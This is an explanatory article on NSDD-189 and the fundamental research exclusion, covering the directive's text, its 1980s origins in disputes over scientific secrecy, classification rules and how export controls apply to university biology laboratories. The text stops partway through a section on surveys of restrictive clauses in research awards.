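# NSDD-189 and the fundamental research exclusion in academic life science

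## What does NSDD-189 say, and whom does it bind?

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan signed on 21 September 1985, sets United States policy on controlling information from federally funded research. It instructs federal agencies to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Where national security requires control, agencies are to use classification, in which an authorised official marks the information as secret and only cleared people who need to know it may see it. Agencies may place no other restriction on the conduct or reporting of such research unless a statute provides for one.

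The directive came out of a Cold War dispute over Soviet access to American technology, and it never uses the word "biology." It matters to university biologists because federal agencies fund much of their work. Under the directive's default, a virologist with an ordinary grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) does not need the agency's permission to publish. Some of that work may be dual-use, meaning that it is legitimate but someone could also use the results to do harm. To keep such a result out of print, an official must classify it or find a statute that allows some other control. HHS, the federal health department and NIH's parent, has listed the directive on its preparedness website alongside presidential policies on biological threats.

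### The text, clause by clause

The Reagan White House's two-page directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

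The definition of "fundamental research" covers applied as well as basic research. A university project to find a vaccine target or improve a diagnostic test counts, just as a study of how a virus enters a cell does. The definition depends on whether results of this kind are usually published and shared, not on how dangerous a particular finding is, so an alarming experiment remains fundamental research. This makes the definition somewhat circular, because if a sponsor and a university agree to keep results private, the work starts to look like proprietary research, which the definition excludes.

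The policy statement begins with the phrase "to the maximum extent possible", which leaves room for exceptions but gives no test for them. The next sentence is firmer. Where national security requires control of information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, it names classification as "the mechanism" and lists no alternative.

Before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, each agency must determine whether classification is appropriate and, if so, control the results through standard classification procedures. It must also review all its awards periodically for potential classification.

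NSDD-189 requires agencies to review the research they fund periodically for possible classification, so an agency may classify work in the third year of a five-year grant. The directive does not set an interval for these reviews or require agencies to report on them. Summaries of the directive tend to omit the reviews. John Marburger, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested at a January 2003 meeting that agencies should classify research before making an award and should rarely depart from that practice, according to *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report for Congress. *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, a chapter of the 2004 National Research Council report on biotechnology and terrorism, likewise placed the decision at the point where the funder and scientist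 agree on the terms of support. Both accounts of the directive are incomplete, but the advice to decide early is sensible, because a laboratory that starts work in the open soon shares it with students, collaborators and conference audiences, and an official cannot easily undo that.

The directive's closing sentence forbids restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". At first, scientists focused mostly on the prohibition. A 1985 *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone that "clearly exempts" unclassified fundamental research from restraints on communication. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, emphasized the exception and called it a loophole. It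 cited as evidence a cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum's writers stressed that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information under statutes written expressly for that purpose, and did not mention the value of openness.

The *Bulletin* was right about the emphasis, though some such exception was unavoidable, because a president cannot cancel an Act of Congress by directive. How much the exception matters depends on which statutes exist. Several bear on a biologist:

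- Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can impose a secrecy order on a patent application, even one that a private person or company wholly owns. The National Academies committee singled this out as relevant to biotechnology.
- The Bioterrorism Response Act of 2002 requires laboratories that hold "select agents", a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, to register them and keep a current inventory. The USA PATRIOT Act bars people from certain countries from access to them.
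- Export-control law requires a licence before anyone sends certain technology abroad. It also covers a "deemed export", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations contain their own exclusion for fundamental research, on conditions that a later section sets out.

Other statutes have less to do with biology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", whoever produces it. The U.S. Code's *Security provisions* for the National Science Foundation (NSF) apply the same rules to any nuclear research the foundation supports. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) also reported that one defence authorization act extended for a year a provision discouraging the Department of Defense from funding fundamental research with certain Russian and Chinese institutions.

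### An instruction to agencies

NSDD-189 is a president's instruction to the executive branch, not an act of Congress, and it binds the agencies that fund research. Such directives stay in force when administrations change, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) explained in a guide to presidential documents, but a later president may generally amend, repeal or replace them. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed NSDD-189 in 2001, but another administration could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The text contains no penalty for an agency that ignores it and no procedure for scientists to complain.

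Legislators have sometimes borrowed from NSDD-189. A House bill on research collaboration, introduced but not enacted, takes its definition of fundamental research from the directive "or any successor document", which allows for the directive's replacement. If enacted, the bill would give the definition statutory force for the purposes of that Act, but the directive's ban on other controls would remain executive policy. Congress can also restrict research without mentioning the directive. The U.S. Code section on research security at the Department of Energy, enacted in 2022, prohibits listed "entities of concern" from working under certain awards unless the Secretary grants a waiver. It doesn't need to refer to NSDD-189, because the directive's ban makes an exception for applicable statutes.

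Much of science falls outside the directive, including proprietary work, industrial development, and research funded by a company or foundation, even when that research takes place in a university laboratory beside a federally funded project. The prohibition applies to restrictions that the government imposes, so journal editors, universities and scientists can still choose to hold a paper back. The directive also does not oblige any agency to fund a proposal. An agency can decline to fund an experiment it considers too dangerous, and on a natural reading this restricts neither the conduct nor the reporting of funded research. It is less clear whether an agency may attach safety or security conditions to its funding. The word "conduct" taken alone would seem to rule them out, but the directive's stated purpose is to control the flow of information, which suggests a narrower meaning.

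### Who may classify, and what

Reagan left the details of classification to "standard classification procedures", and these have changed since 1985. The governing document is now the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed as Executive Order 13526. An official may classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, the power to classify information in the first instance.
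2. The United States government owns the information, controls it, or had it produced by or for itself.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. The ones closest to biology are scientific matters relating to national security and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

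The classification level depends on the expected damage: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage, and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it. The official must also specify a date or event that will end the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most within twenty-five. The narrow exceptions include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

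One line of the order concerns science directly: "Basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security shall not be ..." It mentions only basic research, whereas the directive's definition of fundamental research includes applied work. It also does not protect research clearly related to national security, and an official could plausibly say this of some experiments with dangerous pathogens. The line keeps most of biology from being classified, but it may not protect the small part that worries security officials.

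Few officials in the life-science agencies have the authority to classify information. A companion document, the White House's *Original Classification Authority* (2009), lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the Secretary of Agriculture and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency classify information up to "Secret". It does not list NIH or NSF. Of these three officials, only the health secretary may delegate the power, in writing, so an NIH official could come to hold it. An agency head who lacks the authority but sees an exceptional need to classify must refer the matter to an agency that has both the authority and an interest in the subject. If no such agency is obvious, the case goes to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

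The condition about ownership and control raises the most difficulty for universities. Classification covers the government's own information. The National Academies committee concluded that, apart from nuclear-weapons information and patent applications, it applies in effect "only to work done in government laboratories or under government contract". Most academic biologists work under grants, which are looser arrangements than contracts for a specified product. This raises the question of whether a grant gives the government enough ownership or control of a result to classify it.

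Whether an agency can classify grant-funded research seems to depend on the terms of the award. Under the White House order, agency records include those that a grantee creates, but only where the grant's terms put them under the sponsoring agency's control. Reagan's directive lists grants beside contracts and cooperative agreements, so its drafters plainly expected agencies to be able to classify some grant-funded work. An agency that decides on classification before the award can write the control it needs into the agreement, but if it waits until the third year, an ordinary grant may give it little control over data in the investigator's own notebooks. This is a better reason for the usual advice to classify early than anything in the directive's wording. It also makes the periodic review weaker in practice than the text suggests.

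The order also says that a grantee who produces information and believes it should be classified must protect it and promptly send it to the appropriate agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Agencies use the label "sensitive but unclassified" for information they want to restrict without classifying it, but they have not agreed on what it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department tied the label to the exemptions in freedom-of-information and privacy law, while the Department of Energy extended it to anything whose disclosure could adversely affect "national security or government interests", a phrase broad enough to include economic and agricultural information. An agency may have good reason to keep its own files private under such a label, but using it to restrict the results of unclassified university research conflicts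 with NSDD-189 unless a statute authorizes the restriction. AIP reported that Mary Sue Coleman, then president of the Association of American Universities, made this objection to a 2019 bill that would have required students from China, Russia and Iran to get government approval for work on "sensitive" projects. Her argument was one of principle, since Congress could have enacted the bill regardless of the directive.

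### A virology grant from proposal to paper

Suppose a virologist at a public university asks NIH to fund a study of how a respiratory virus adapts to a new host. Before making the award, NIH must determine whether classification is appropriate. For nearly all such proposals, it will decide that it isn't. If a programme officer sees a clear connection to weapons, the health secretary, or someone to whom the secretary has delegated the authority in writing, makes the decision. Classification would probably end the project as planned, because students and postdoctoral researchers without clearances could not take part. The Congressional Research Service noted that Duke University refuses classified research, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins University keep it in separate facilities. NIH could also decline to fund the proposal.

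If NIH makes an award without classifying the research, it may not add a clause giving itself approval over publications, at least on the plain words of the directive. But other parts of the government, including the Department of Energy and the Army Research Laboratory, have occasionally put publication restrictions into research contracts. University administrators objected that such clauses from the Department of Defense might violate NSDD-189, and Marburger replied that the department's use of them was consistent with earlier policy. A university that accepts such a clause risks losing the export-control exclusion for the project.

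Statutes apply during the project whether or not anyone has classified the work. If the virus is a select agent, the university must register it and control who handles it. If the university applies for a patent on a vaccine from the project, the government could impose a secrecy order on the application.

In the third year, the group unexpectedly finds that one change makes the virus more harmful. If the virologist thinks the result requires classification, she must protect it and send it to the government for a decision within 30 days. NIH may also notice the result during a periodic review and take it to an official with authority to classify it. That official has to name the category, describe the damage and show that the government owns or controls the information. If the official can do all this, the result becomes secret mid-grant, and group members without clearance lose access to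 it. If not, NIH can ask the virologist to delay the paper or leave out details, and she may agree, but the directive gives the agency no power to insist.

She then submits the manuscript. The journal's editors may ask for changes or reject it on security grounds, since the directive does not bind them. Once the paper is published, classifying it would protect little. Under the White House order, officials who want to reclassify information that the government has declassified and released must first show that they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it. That rule does not strictly apply to the virologist's result, which was never secret, but officials would face the same practical obstacle because readers in other countries already have copies.

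## Why did the Reagan administration make classification the only control?

The Reagan administration considered restrictions short of classification before it issued NSDD-189. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, proposed limited restrictions of this kind for a small "gray area" of university research. Pentagon officials at first accepted the idea but later dropped it as unworkable. By then several university presidents had told them that they could not sign contracts giving the government a veto over publication. The remaining choice was to classify a project or leave it unrestricted, except where a statute applied. Critics attacked that exception as soon as the text came out.

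### From machines to know-how

For most of the Cold War, American officials tried to keep weapons, machines and military documents out of Soviet hands. Trade and scientific exchange with the Soviet Union grew during the détente of the 1970s, and the Pentagon began to worry about knowledge reaching the Soviets as well. In 1976, a Defense Science Board task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, published *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually known as the Bucy report. It advised the government to focus export controls on design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", and to relax controls on most finished products.

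Bucy's group ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. Complete factories and licences with extensive teaching came near the top, and commercial literature and trade exhibits came at the bottom. Journal articles were not on the list. The group expressed some concern about government-to-government scientific exchanges and about citizens of Communist countries who trained at American institutes, but it gave little support for stopping physicists from giving talks.

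Its emphasis on knowledge still shaped the Export Administration Act of 1979, in which Congress shifted attention from goods to technologies and called for a list of militarily critical ones. The Pentagon's list ran to about 700 pages, some of them classified. Under the arms-export regulations, disclosing technical data to a foreign national at a symposium inside the United States already counted as an export.

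After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, officials began to apply these powers to scientific meetings, according to *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, Wallerstein's (1982) paper for Corson's panel. In February 1980 they told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit Communist-bloc scientists to a conference on bubble memory, a form of computer storage. That December the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast integrated circuits suggested that export rules might cover unclassified results and that only citizens and immigrants should work on the projects. Five university presidents wrote in protest that the "only realistic way" to contain such research was to classify the whole programme. They thought this would defeat its purpose, because most of their scientists would rather change fields than do classified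 work.

The largest clash came in August 1982, at an optics conference in San Diego. According to *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (Physics Today, 1983), the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram the night before the opening, warning that some presentations might violate export regulations. The next morning, Defense Department representatives called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether their papers had been cleared. One engineer said nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but the penalties for an export violation were frightening enough. Others received direct orders to withdraw. One was Professor Hajime Sakai, and *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) describes his two papers. In all, speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

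Most of those papers came from government employees or from work that the Defense Department had paid for, so the department could have reviewed them months earlier. Officials were also inconsistent about what needed protection. In February 1983 speakers cancelled a session on military fibre optics in New Orleans after an Army command labelled one paper sensitive. In the exhibit hall of the same meeting, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fibre system that might be used in an antitank missile, and the command did not complain.

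### The Corson panel's evidence

The Defense Department helped pay for Corson's study, and intelligence agencies briefed the panel. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), soon known as the Corson report, the panel agreed with the Pentagon that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. It disagreed about how much of the technology came from universities. When the panel looked closely at cases of significant loss, nobody could show it a documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The more serious losses came through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade, and resale by recipients in other countries.

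The panel also gave reasons to expect this pattern. Soviet weapons designers were conservative and slow to adopt new science, and secrecy inside the Soviet system kept researchers and designers apart. Published results rarely contain the practical steps needed to manufacture anything. People learn those steps by working beside someone who knows them, so the panel worried less about journal articles than about a foreign visitor who spent a long time working on a microelectronics project.

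The panel acknowledged that its evidence was negative. A lack of documented cases did not mean that the Soviets were not trying, and a large volume of information had no doubt reached them through open science. The panel also had to rely on what the agencies chose to show it. According to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a 1986 article in the *MRS Bulletin*, the Pentagon later said in a report it publicised in September 1985 that, by Soviet estimates, material collected at about 35 conferences had saved military research projects roughly 100 man-years of effort. Even at face value, that is a small saving for a superpower's military research. In the directive he signed within days of that report, Reagan accepted the Corson panel's finding that universities and open communication were a minor channel, but warned that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry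 and government.

The panel also argued that secrecy would harm the United States. Open publication exposes a result to the best critics in the world, who catch logical errors and unsupported interpretations before others build on them. It also lets researchers borrow methods from fields they don't follow. The panel's main historical example was the transistor. It argued that the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s had given the American electronics industry its lead. The panel doubted that officials could keep findings from Soviet scientists without also keeping them from American ones, and noted that the United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of the technology in question.

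The National Academies panel preferred a strategy it called "security by accomplishment", in which the country would stay ahead by inventing faster and accept that rivals would read its journals. This works only if American industry and the armed forces can turn new science into equipment sooner than the adversary can. The panel believed they could, but in a footnote it reported the contrary argument that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and so might introduce new technology faster. It admitted that it had not been able to explore this point.

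### The gray area

The panel concluded that the vast majority of university research, basic or applied, should face no restrictions, and that the government should consider classifying work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between the two lay a few fields, chiefly parts of microelectronics, where basic research ran directly into manufacturing. It would allow restrictions there only if a technology met all four of these criteria:

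1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science reaches application in a short time.
2. It has a clear and direct military use, or it has both civilian and military uses and the work concerns manufacturing methods.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly nations that could supply it have equally secure controls.

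The science of aerodynamic design has obvious military importance, but it fails the first test because the field is mature and changes slowly. Large-scale integrated circuits might pass all four.

Even for a technology that met its criteria, the panel would permit only two restrictions, both written into the research contract. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on the project, but not from the building or from classroom courses. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal, and would then have 60 days to seek changes. It could not order changes, and the university would keep the right to publish unless the government classified the work. The panel wanted agencies to count these restrictions regularly, and said they should not use export regulations for gray-area research.

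### Why officials dropped the middle category

The idea gained support at first. In September 1982 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, asked the armed services to require advance copies of papers from basic research, "for comment and not for approval". In April 1983 a forum of university presidents and defence officials, co-chaired by DeLauer, endorsed Corson's principles, including the gray area. Agreement across the government was harder to reach. A White House working group met up to three times a week early that year and wrote seven drafts, but disbanded without winning full support for any of them.

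By May 1984 DeLauer had changed his mind. According to Physics Today's *Reagan issues order on science secrecy* (1985), he had found the gray area unworkable and wanted agencies to label research classified or unclassified when they issued funding agreements. He argued over the wording "for the better part of a year" with Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who led the push for tighter controls. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, pressed the White House side not to raise new barriers. Neither the directive nor the White House (1985) statement announcing it explained why there was no middle category, so the reasons have to come from the people who took part in the dispute.

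One reason was the difficulty of deciding which unclassified research to restrict. The officials who managed the contracts would have to apply criteria like Corson's to each project. Leo Young, a Pentagon research official, conceded to Physics Today (1984) that these officials "may not be aware of the subtleties of research". He said that in most circumstances their "bible" was the 700-page list of critical technologies, which Corson's panel had judged useless as a guide to controlling scientific communication. Classification also requires judgment, and Pentagon officials often disagreed about what to classify. But it has a formal procedure, and once an official has decided, everyone involved knows which rules apply.

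Timing was another reason. In San Diego, researchers learned that they might be breaking the law only after they had finished their work and travelled to the conference. If an agency decides whether to classify a project before it makes an award, a university can refuse the project before any student has begun a thesis on it. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, made much the same point in the Physics Today editorial welcoming the directive. He wrote that classification was "clear-cut" and well understood, and that many campuses would respond by declining the work.

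Making classification the only control also made the government responsible for deciding what to restrict. Under the export rules, a speaker had to guess whether a talk needed a licence, and the Pentagon stamped some papers with warnings of up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Four days before Reagan signed the directive, the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies wrote to the defense secretary to object to a new kind of session, "unclassified but with limited access", which they refused to sponsor. They said that the government had to be responsible for controls. An agency that can restrict information only by classifying it has to make a formal decision and accept the drawback, which Perle himself described as a narrower circle of people whose work might benefit from the information.

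Universities had not objected to everything in Corson's middle category. In 1984 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT warned that they could not accept contracts that "would require government approval of publication". Corson's 60-day review had expressly ruled out such approval, so the warning suggests they expected the government's right to comment to become a right to approve. In return for a clear line between classified and open research, they accepted that work the government considered too sensitive to publish would probably leave the campus altogether.

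The standard for classifying information was also looser in 1985 than it is now. Reagan's order of April 1982 had told officials to protect information when in doubt, which reversed President Jimmy Carter's rule. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice-president, complained that the order let them classify academic projects already under way. However, Physics Today (1982) reported that the final draft exempted basic research, which earlier drafts had not. A White House official said in 1985 that there was no evidence of the abuses Shattuck feared.

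### The loophole and the reply

Critics focused on the directive's last clause. The directive included three phrases that the Pentagon's 1984 version had not, "to the maximum extent possible", "where the national security requires control" and "except as provided in applicable US statutes". Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, stressed the third in his cover memorandum. A House committee staff member joked that it would be preposterous to expect the "hawks" to leave any gap through which useful research could reach the Soviet bloc.

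The charge of a loophole, which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* pressed most directly, had substance because of the statutes involved. *Physics Today* counted four. Two covered nuclear weapons and patents, and the other two were the export-control laws, which officials had relied on in San Diego. Congress had recently added another power through legislation on "sensitive, non-classified information," which Secretary Caspar Weinberger described as helpful in a letter from the Department of Defense (1985) six months before the directive. That spring, the Pentagon restricted about 30 more optics papers at a meeting in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) noted that the White House planned to keep tightening export controls and classifying more information, while leaving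 basic research alone.

Those who welcomed the directive acknowledged the exception. Branscomb wrote that it "bears watching" and that the National Security Council was obliged to keep the export regulations faithful to the president's policy. Robert Rosenzweig, president of the Association of American Universities, said that the officials who favoured secrecy were still in place and effective, but that the directive gave their opponents "an important argument". On this view, the directive was useful because universities could cite it in the next dispute, over how the Commerce Department would rewrite its rules.

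Events the following year gave both sides some support. The Commerce Department's draft rules of May 1986 adopted the directive's definition of fundamental research and stated that university research would normally qualify. The Air Force promised to tell researchers when a contract was signed whether controls applied, and not to add any later. But a few of the Pentagon's university contracts for more applied work still carried a notice that export controls might apply, so a middle category survived in practice, applied contract by contract. The definition also caused trouble. Stephen Gould of the American Association for the Advancement of Science pointed out that scientists had not commonly used the term "fundamental research" before the 1984 draft, and a security official at the Department of Energy estimated that at least ten definitions were in circulation there.

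In October 1986 John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, revived restrictions on "sensitive" information in a new form by issuing a policy on unclassified data in computer systems. Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987) described this as renewing the fight after an "uneasy truce". The policy could have given defence and intelligence officials a say over who used government databases, including Medline, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. By May 1987 Physics Today (1987) was reporting the policy's end.

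### Biology at the edge of the argument

Medline was one of the few parts of the dispute that involved biology. The people who fought over the directive were thinking of lasers, infrared optics, microchips and computer storage. Corson's panel had liaison representatives from physics, chemistry, geophysics and electrical engineering societies, but none from a biological society or NIH. It cited monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target, as a fast-moving field that needed no controls, because the panel could see no way for the research to produce a significant military advance. When Robert Park of the American Physical Society brought up biology at a Senate hearing in 1986, he argued for openness by pointing out that Soviet biology had fallen far behind after years of official support for Trofim Lysenko's false genetics.

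The argument assumed that the adversary was a state with an arms industry. The panel's third criterion covered only Soviet military advantage. The panel acknowledged that transfers to other countries might one day matter more, but left them for further study. Its points about errors, foreign sources and the gap between a published result and practical skill apply to pathogens with little change. Two of its other arguments fit less well. Slow procurement and conservative weapons designers limit what a government can do with a new finding, but they don't limit a small group that wants to cause an outbreak. And a country can stay ahead of a military rival by inventing faster, but a lead in virology protects people from a deliberate release only if it yields vaccines, treatments or detection in time.

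## How does the exclusion work in export law and in a university laboratory?

NSDD-189 instructs federal agencies, but export-control law applies to everyone in the country, including universities and individual scientists. Laboratories therefore rely on a separate provision in the export regulations, the fundamental research exclusion. Information falls outside the regulations if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it, so they can share it with a foreign colleague without a licence. The exclusion does not cover pathogens or equipment, and a university can lose it by signing a contract that gives a sponsor control over publication.

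### From the directive to the regulations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology with possible military uses, including many pathogens. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. Academic biologists mostly deal with BIS.

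The directive's closing exception leaves export statutes, among other laws, in force, so the directive alone could not free a laboratory from licensing. The Commerce Department did that by writing the directive's idea into its own rules, beginning with the 1986 draft. The department could therefore narrow the exclusion while the directive stayed in place, and if a president withdrew the directive, the exclusion would remain until the department changed it.

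The current EAR text, section 734.8, dates from June 2016. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* places such technology or software outside the EAR if it "is intended to be published." Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted any restrictions to protect commercial secrets or national security.

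That last condition makes the regulation stricter than the directive. Under the directive, a project's status depends on what usually happens to results of its kind, while under the EAR it also depends on what the project's researchers have agreed to. But the regulation is more generous about funding, which doesn't have to be federal. A project that a foundation or a company pays for can qualify.

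Researchers only have to intend to publish their work for the exclusion to apply, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that it applies whether or not a journal accepts the work. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018), authors may also send a manuscript meant for publication to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, and to the organisers of open conferences.

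The ITAR reach a similar result by treating fundamental research as part of the public domain. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists it alongside newsstands, libraries and open conferences, but only for research "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." Under the current version, quoted in Oklahoma State University's staff guidance, university research is not fundamental if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply to it.

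### Deemed exports

Export law also applies inside the United States, so it can affect a laboratory that never sends anything abroad. When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen in Boston, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, BIS's guidance for laboratories, specifies the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A release can happen through a conversation, a document, or a close look at equipment. Lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, don't count as foreign for this purpose.

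A deemed export involves technology or source code, so letting a foreign scientist handle a dangerous pathogen or enter a high-containment laboratory is not one. BIS asks whether she is receiving controlled information, which in biology mainly means technology "required" for developing or producing a listed agent. "Required" technology is only the information peculiarly responsible for the controlled characteristics.

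BIS also controls "use" technology for equipment such as fermenters, but it defines "use" as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the equipment, all six together. A researcher who learns only to operate a fermenter therefore hasn't received "use" technology.

Nationality matters more for equipment technology than for pathogen technology. According to *BIS Licensing for Biological Commodities*, a set of University of New Mexico training slides, technology for developing or producing biological agents needs a licence for every country. For equipment technology, the slides list an exemption for members of the Australia Group, whose governments coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials.

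### What the exclusion leaves out

Biologists most often go wrong when they ship samples. A paper about a pathogen may need no licence even though a vial of the same pathogen needs one for every destination. BIS's 2021 *Order Relating to Princeton University* concerned 37 shipments of strains of an animal pathogen to research institutions overseas between 2013 and 2018. The samples were worth about $27,000. Princeton had reported the shipments itself, and it settled for a $54,000 penalty and two audits without admitting or denying the charges.

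Indiana University's stock centre sent fruit flies carrying a gene for one part of the toxin ricin to laboratories in 16 countries. BIS (2024) counted 42 violations, although it acknowledged that the modified genes had never endangered public health. The university admitted the conduct and accepted training obligations and a suspended ban on certain exports, but was not fined. The maximum administrative penalty at the time was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

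The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology brought into the project from outside. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, distinguishes the results of research from the technology used to carry it out. If a manufacturer gives a group confidential design data for a controlled filter, those data remain controlled even if the group plans to publish its own results. Since January 2025, this has also mattered for some newer laboratory instruments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, a law firm's summary, describes licence requirements for these instruments and for the technology to develop or produce them.

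Work abroad is harder to classify. The ITAR exclusion doesn't cover it, because that exclusion applies only to accredited institutions in the United States. Section 734.8 of the EAR doesn't mention location, but the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, says university research must take place in the United States to qualify. The guide cites an old ITAR section number, and its reading of the EAR may also be outdated. Either way, a project overseas usually needs samples and instruments, which the exclusion doesn't cover regardless of where the work happens.

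### How a university loses it

A university usually loses the exclusion through the terms of a contract it signs. If the contract lets the government withhold permission to publish or bar non-citizens from the project, BIS treats this as a specific national security control, and the results become subject to the EAR. A company's right to keep results secret has the same effect. Under BIS's guidance for laboratories, university research on carriers for the typhoid bacterium qualifies if the group publishes and shares the results, but university research on the anthrax bacterium with restrictions on publication does not.

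Some sponsor reviews are harmless. A sponsor may read a manuscript to make sure that publication won't compromise patent rights, as long as this causes only a temporary delay. It may also check that the authors haven't inadvertently disclosed proprietary information that it gave them. Neither check lets the sponsor suppress the university's findings. Universities routinely agree to such checks. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* that 94.4 percent of 160 institutions let sponsors delay publication to look for proprietary information.

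A contract that merely reminds the university of export law, or of the government's right to classify, doesn't count as a control. Results that lose the exclusion regain it once every restriction has expired or the sponsor has removed it. Losing the exclusion puts the information back under the EAR, but a licence is needed only if the information is of a controlled kind and the EAR requires a licence for the recipient's country.

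### One laboratory, item by item

For example, a microbiology laboratory at an American university might study a bacterium on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. The list includes every select agent and some other pathogens, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations*. In this example, NIH funds the laboratory's main project through an ordinary grant with no limits on publication. A company funds a smaller project and has lent the laboratory a confidential process for producing the bacterium. One of the postdocs is a foreign citizen on a temporary visa.

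| What happens | Export licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The postdoc handles the bacterium in the containment laboratory | No | Access to a pathogen is not a release of technology |
| A colleague teaches her standard techniques from the literature | No | The information is already public |
| She sees unpublished results from the NIH project | No | They arise from fundamental research, and the group means to publish them |
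| She operates a controlled fermenter | No | Operation alone is not "use" |
| She reads the company's confidential process | Almost certainly | It came from outside, and the company forbids publication |
| She sees results from the company project, which the company may check for its own data | No | The check doesn't limit the university's findings |
| She sees those results, but the company can veto publication | Yes, if they are technology for developing or producing the bacterium | The university has accepted a proprietary restriction |
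| She emails a draft paper to a co-author abroad | No | Authors may send drafts meant for publication |
| The laboratory ships the bacterium to that co-author | Yes | The exclusion doesn't cover materials |

The table concerns export licences only. If the bacterium is a select agent, the separate rules on registration and access still apply.

For the company's process, the university can apply for a licence, keep the file away from the postdoc, or persuade the company to allow publication. Keeping the file away is probably the easiest, though the postdoc then cannot join some of the small group's conversations. Universities do make mistakes of this kind, and BIS had received nine disclosures from them about possible deemed-export violations by August 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says*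 (2024).

The table also assumes that the group wants to publish everything. Suppose the NIH project produces an alarming result and the principal investigator leaves a technical detail out of the paper. Under a note to section 734.8, information becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher decides to restrict it, if it otherwise falls within the regulations' scope. If the detail counts as technology for producing the bacterium, she may then need a licence to discuss it with her own postdoc, who may have discovered it. Voluntary government review doesn't avoid the problem, because research under such review counts as "intended to be published" only when its release is consistent with the review and any resulting controls. The drafters were probably thinking of trade secrets, but in biology the rule puts a scientist who publishes everything in a simpler legal position than one who withholds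 something out of caution.

### Counting the clauses

In practice, the exclusion depends largely on the terms that contracting officers put into awards. From 2001, universities complained that restrictive clauses were becoming more common. Two university associations, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which works on the terms of federal research funding, asked 20 universities to record every such clause for about six months.

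The first survey, AAU and COGR's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, ran from July 2003 to January 2004 and found 138 restrictions, 105 of them on publication. The most common, which appeared 47 times, was a Defense Department clause usually called the 7000 clause. It requires a contracting officer's approval to release any unclassified information about the contract.

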